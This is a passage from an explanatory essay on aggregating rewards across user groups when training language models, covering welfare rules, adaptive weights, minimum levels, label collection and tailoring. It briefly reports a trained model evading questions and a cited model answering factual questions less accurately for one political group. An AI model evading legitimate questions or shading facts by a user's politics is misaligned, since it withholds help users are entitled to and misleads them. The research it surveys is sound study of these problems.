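| −∞ (minimum) | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.69 | 4 | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| 0 (average) | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 9.31 | 4 | 1.62 | 8.31 |
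| ∞ (maximum) | 10 | 4 | 2 | 9 |

At α = −1, the developer gets the rich answer in the measurement example but still gets c in the other one. The developer avoids c only if α is above about −0.08, where the objective is almost an ordinary average. If the developer averages each group's scores first, every negative α selects the even mixture.

With a negative α, the value exceeds the lowest score by at most log(N)/|α|, which is 0.69 for two groups and α = −1. In that case, switching to a higher-rated policy can never reduce the lowest score by more than 0.69, however much the other group gains. The mixed objective has no such limit, because a large enough rise in the average can outweigh any loss. A developer who worries about inflated scores in one group's reward model might prefer the rule with the limit, although whether 0.69 is small or large depends on the scale of the scores.

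### Weights that follow each group's record

The adaptive method of Srewa and colleagues starts from this family but gives each group its own changing weight:

1. Keep a running score for each group, made up of 80% of its previous value and 20% of its latest average reward.
2. Give each group a weight proportional to exp((1 − running score)/0.1), and scale the weights to add up to 1.
3. For each answer, multiply each group's reward by its weight, and take the logarithm of the average exponential.
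4. If rewards are already almost equal across groups, use the plain average instead.

Two groups with running scores of 0.5 and 0.4 get weights of 27% and 73%. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%.

The method combines rewards one answer at a time, but the weights depend on how each group has fared over many answers, which largely corrects the per-response fault. If the scores in the a/b/c example are divided by ten to fit the method's scale from 0 to 1, and the groups have equal weights, the combined reward is 0.28 for a and b and 0.20 for c. If training then favours a, group B falls behind and its weight rises. When that weight reaches 73%, the combined reward is 0.43 for b, 0.20 for c and 0.14 for a. Training should move back and forth between a and b and seldom favour c. This may be one reason why adaptive aggregation served the worst-off country better than minimum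 aggregation in all three ranking tests on GlobalQA.

Adaptive weights do not solve the low-ceiling problem, since a group whose scores cannot rise keeps a high weight whatever the model does.

### Penalising low scores more heavily

A developer can also transform each reward before adding the rewards together. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies a common assumption in economics, that each extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. The method sets a threshold for an acceptable reward, multiplies any shortfall by a penalty, and shrinks gains above the threshold.

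They tested this on helpfulness and harmlessness rather than on groups of people, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. In their best version the threshold is 0. A harmlessness reward of −3 becomes −6, while a reward of 3 becomes log(4), or 1.39. Suppose one reply scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. A plain sum gives each reply 2. After the transformation, the first is worth −1 and the second 1.69.

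Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with and without the transformation and had a larger Gemma model compare the replies. The model trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties.

Removing the extra penalty below the threshold while still shrinking the gains above it sharply reduced helpfulness, because the model began to evade questions. This is surprising, since a lighter penalty for harmful replies should make evasion less attractive. The result suggests that developers cannot predict evasiveness from the shape of a reward function and have to test for it.

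Applying the transformation to groups would not correct the per-response fault. In the a/b/c example, with the threshold at 4 and the same settings, answer a would be worth −6.05 and answer c 0. But the threshold does introduce the idea that a group's score can be good enough.

### A minimum level for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues turn that idea into a requirement that each group's rate reach at least a chosen minimum, rather than that all rates be equal. Lowering a better-served group's rate doesn't help meet this requirement, so a developer has no reason to level down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss to one group only if it is necessary to improve another group's position.

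They tested the approach on the Adult census data by adjusting the classifier's cut-off separately for each group. As with Fairlearn, requiring equal selection rates lowered the advantaged group's rate. When they instead raised the required minimum rate step by step, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. But for the same degree of equality, the classifiers that levelled up were typically less accurate overall than those that met a parity constraint.

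A minimum level suits sufficientarians, who want everyone to have enough. They can therefore object to a model that serves one group badly without objecting to a gap between two groups it serves well. Under the simplest version of this rule, a developer would choose the policy with the highest average score among those that give each group at least the minimum.

In the a/b/c example, suppose the minimum level is 4. If it applies to each group's average, the developer can choose any mixture that gives answer a between 40% and 60% of the time and answer b the rest. The average across groups is then 5. If it applies to each answer, only c qualifies. So a minimum level, like the other rules, must apply to averages to avoid the bland answer.

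Setting the level is the hard part. In the measurement example, a minimum of 0.9 lets the developer always give the rich answer, a minimum of 0.95 allows it half the time, and a minimum of 1.0 rules it out. A minimum of 1.1 is impossible to meet, so the developer needs another rule. If the level equals the highest achievable minimum, the rule becomes max-min with the average as a tie-break, so steep trade-offs return. If the level is very low, the rule is little more than averaging.

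In one comparison by Mittelstadt and colleagues, raising women's selection rate until it matched men's achieved parity without lowering the men's rate. Raising it only as far as an ordinary parity method would left a gap but kept more accuracy. They argue that nobody can choose between these options on mathematical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how much harm is acceptable in a particular use. People can debate what share of cancers a classifier should find, but a minimum reward of 4 has no comparable meaning, so a developer would do better to base the minimum on something users can judge, such as the share of replies they find adequate.

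Fixed weights can sometimes secure the same result. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a planner can choose weights to ensure that everyone reaches some minimum, and that equal weighting is also a value judgment. But in the a/b/c example, equal weights give every mixture of a and b the same average, so a mixture that meets the minimum ranks no higher than one that gives one group almost nothing.

### Asking the right people

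A developer needs better data to make the scores more accurate, because changing how the scores are combined does not improve them. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply welfare rules to collecting this data. They consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and uses an AI model to predict the rest. The predictions are less accurate for some people than for others.

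The method first estimates how inaccurate each guess is, using predictions from three other models. It then collects the label that most increases a welfare function, updates that person's estimated accuracy, and repeats. One setting controls how much priority goes to people whose preferences the data represent poorly. Its values range from maximising average accuracy to approaching max-min. At the stronger of the two main settings, a person with an accuracy score of 0.75 gets about 59% more weight than someone at 0.85.

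They tested this on simulated people with written profiles. Models trained with human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on AI guesses alone and training on correct labels for every comparison. Thirteen human raters also ranked the models' replies by how well they suited each profile. On average, the new method ranked about as well as a model trained on all the correct labels, although raters put the latter first more often.

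Most of the benefit came from finding the inaccurate guesses rather than from giving priority to the worst-off. On the African profiles, with labels weighted only by average accuracy, the least accurately represented tenth scored 87.5% under the new method and 81.8% when the developer chose labels at random. Giving strong priority to poorly represented people raised that tenth's score by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four main datasets.

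Giving priority to a chosen group had a larger effect. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly selected tenth of people, that tenth received more than a third of the labels and its score rose by 9 to 10 points. The average score and the score of the worst-represented tenth both fell. Favouring a group that a developer chose in advance can therefore harm the people who are actually worst off.

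### Giving different groups different answers

All these rules still select one policy for everyone. If the model can identify a user's group, it can give answer a to group A and answer b to group B in the earlier example. Each group then scores 10, compared with 5 under the best shared policy. The conflict disappears because neither group has to accept the other's answer.

Brodkey and colleagues designed a training method in 2026 to give the worst-off group priority. It learns a separate mixture of answers for each group, and someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of their mixtures. Each time a user makes a comparison, the method updates the mixtures of all that user's groups. It compares each group with the best fixed mixture for that group, rather than with other groups as a max-min rule does. A group that is hard to please therefore doesn't keep the others from getting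 better results.

With enough data, the method guarantees that no fixed mixture beats the learned policy by much in any group's pairwise choices. How much this says about satisfaction depends on how closely people's choices follow their preferences. If β measures that closeness, then in the limit a group's best attainable satisfaction is at most this many times what it gets:

(β/2) · (exp(β) + 1) / (exp(β) − 1)

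The limit rises from 1.08 when β = 1 to 2.07 when β = 4, because it is harder to tell how strongly people feel when their choices are nearly certain. Small groups require more data overall, because the error depends on how many sampled users belong to each group.

In the coffee experiment, tailoring reduced the average ratio for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages, education and tastes. The worst-served group's ratio was 1.36 with a single policy and 1.07 with tailoring. Every group did better with tailoring in both studies, so the worst-served group did not gain at another's expense. However, both studies involved choosing from a short list rather than training a language model to write.

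Tailoring fails when the model misjudges the user. If it identifies the group correctly 80% of the time, each group averages 8 in the a/b/c example, which is still better than under any shared policy. But a user whom the model misidentifies may get 0 on every question, whereas the even mixture would give that user an average close to 5 over many questions. A bereaved user whom the model mistakes for a believer could receive unwelcome prayers throughout the conversation. The model can avoid much of this risk by asking the user what would help.

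### Several views in one answer

A model can also put both perspectives into a single reply. Suppose a combined answer in the a/b/c example scored 7 with each group because people found what they wanted and skipped the rest. It would beat both c and the mixture, and even the per-response minimum would select it. If people instead disliked seeing the other group's answer and gave the combination a 3, it would be worse than c.

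A combined answer works best where users want to know what others think. Someone who asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre may be glad to see the strongest case on each side, but someone who has just lost a parent may not want to choose between a prayer and a secular reflection. Combined answers are also longer, and they can become bland if the model reduces each view to a sentence that nobody would dispute.

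### Objections to tailoring

Tailoring raises a privacy problem because the model needs information about the user. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that it could use custom instructions, settings and stored memories. Their method requires data on each user's groups both in training and afterwards. For a message about grief, the relevant group might be the user's religion. Srewa and colleagues' method keeps each group's preference data private during training, but the model in use must still learn or infer which answer suits a particular person.

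People may also hear mainly what they already believe. A user who asks about immigration and always receives arguments from their own side may rate every answer highly, so the group's score would rise even as the user lost touch with other views. The score would reflect this harm only if the user noticed it and minded. Presenting several views would help, but it might lower the score.

Tailored answers can also affect people outside the conversation. One group might prefer replies that insult another group or make it easier to cheat customers. The scores would count the users' satisfaction but leave out the harm to everyone else. Developers therefore need some limits that do not vary with the user's preferences.

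Some questions need the same answer for everyone. A model may explain a drug's side effects differently to a nurse and a teenager, but the side effects are the same. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which one model answered 54% of objective questions correctly for Trump supporters and 62% for Obama supporters. It also notes that telling a model to ignore user characteristics such as political allegiance often brings only slight improvements and may make its replies overly neutral. Trying to treat groups alike can therefore make replies bland even without a max-min objective.

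Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to vary its style but not its facts. The model answers each question for several groups, receives feedback on where the answers disagree, and tries again. Its reward depends on accuracy and on how well the style suits the group. The training objective sums the logarithms of the groups' total rewards, which favours a high Nash product. It also includes a penalty for each group whose accuracy differs from the average. They report smaller gaps between groups and better accuracy and personalisation.

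The penalty on gaps could still reward levelling down if a developer set it too high. Suppose the model answers correctly for only one of two groups. Leaving aside style and the logarithms, the total reward is 1 minus the penalty. If the model gives both groups a wrong answer, there is no gap and the total is 0. With a penalty above 1, the developer would be training the model to give two wrong answers rather than one right one. Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group would protect the worse-served group without this risk.
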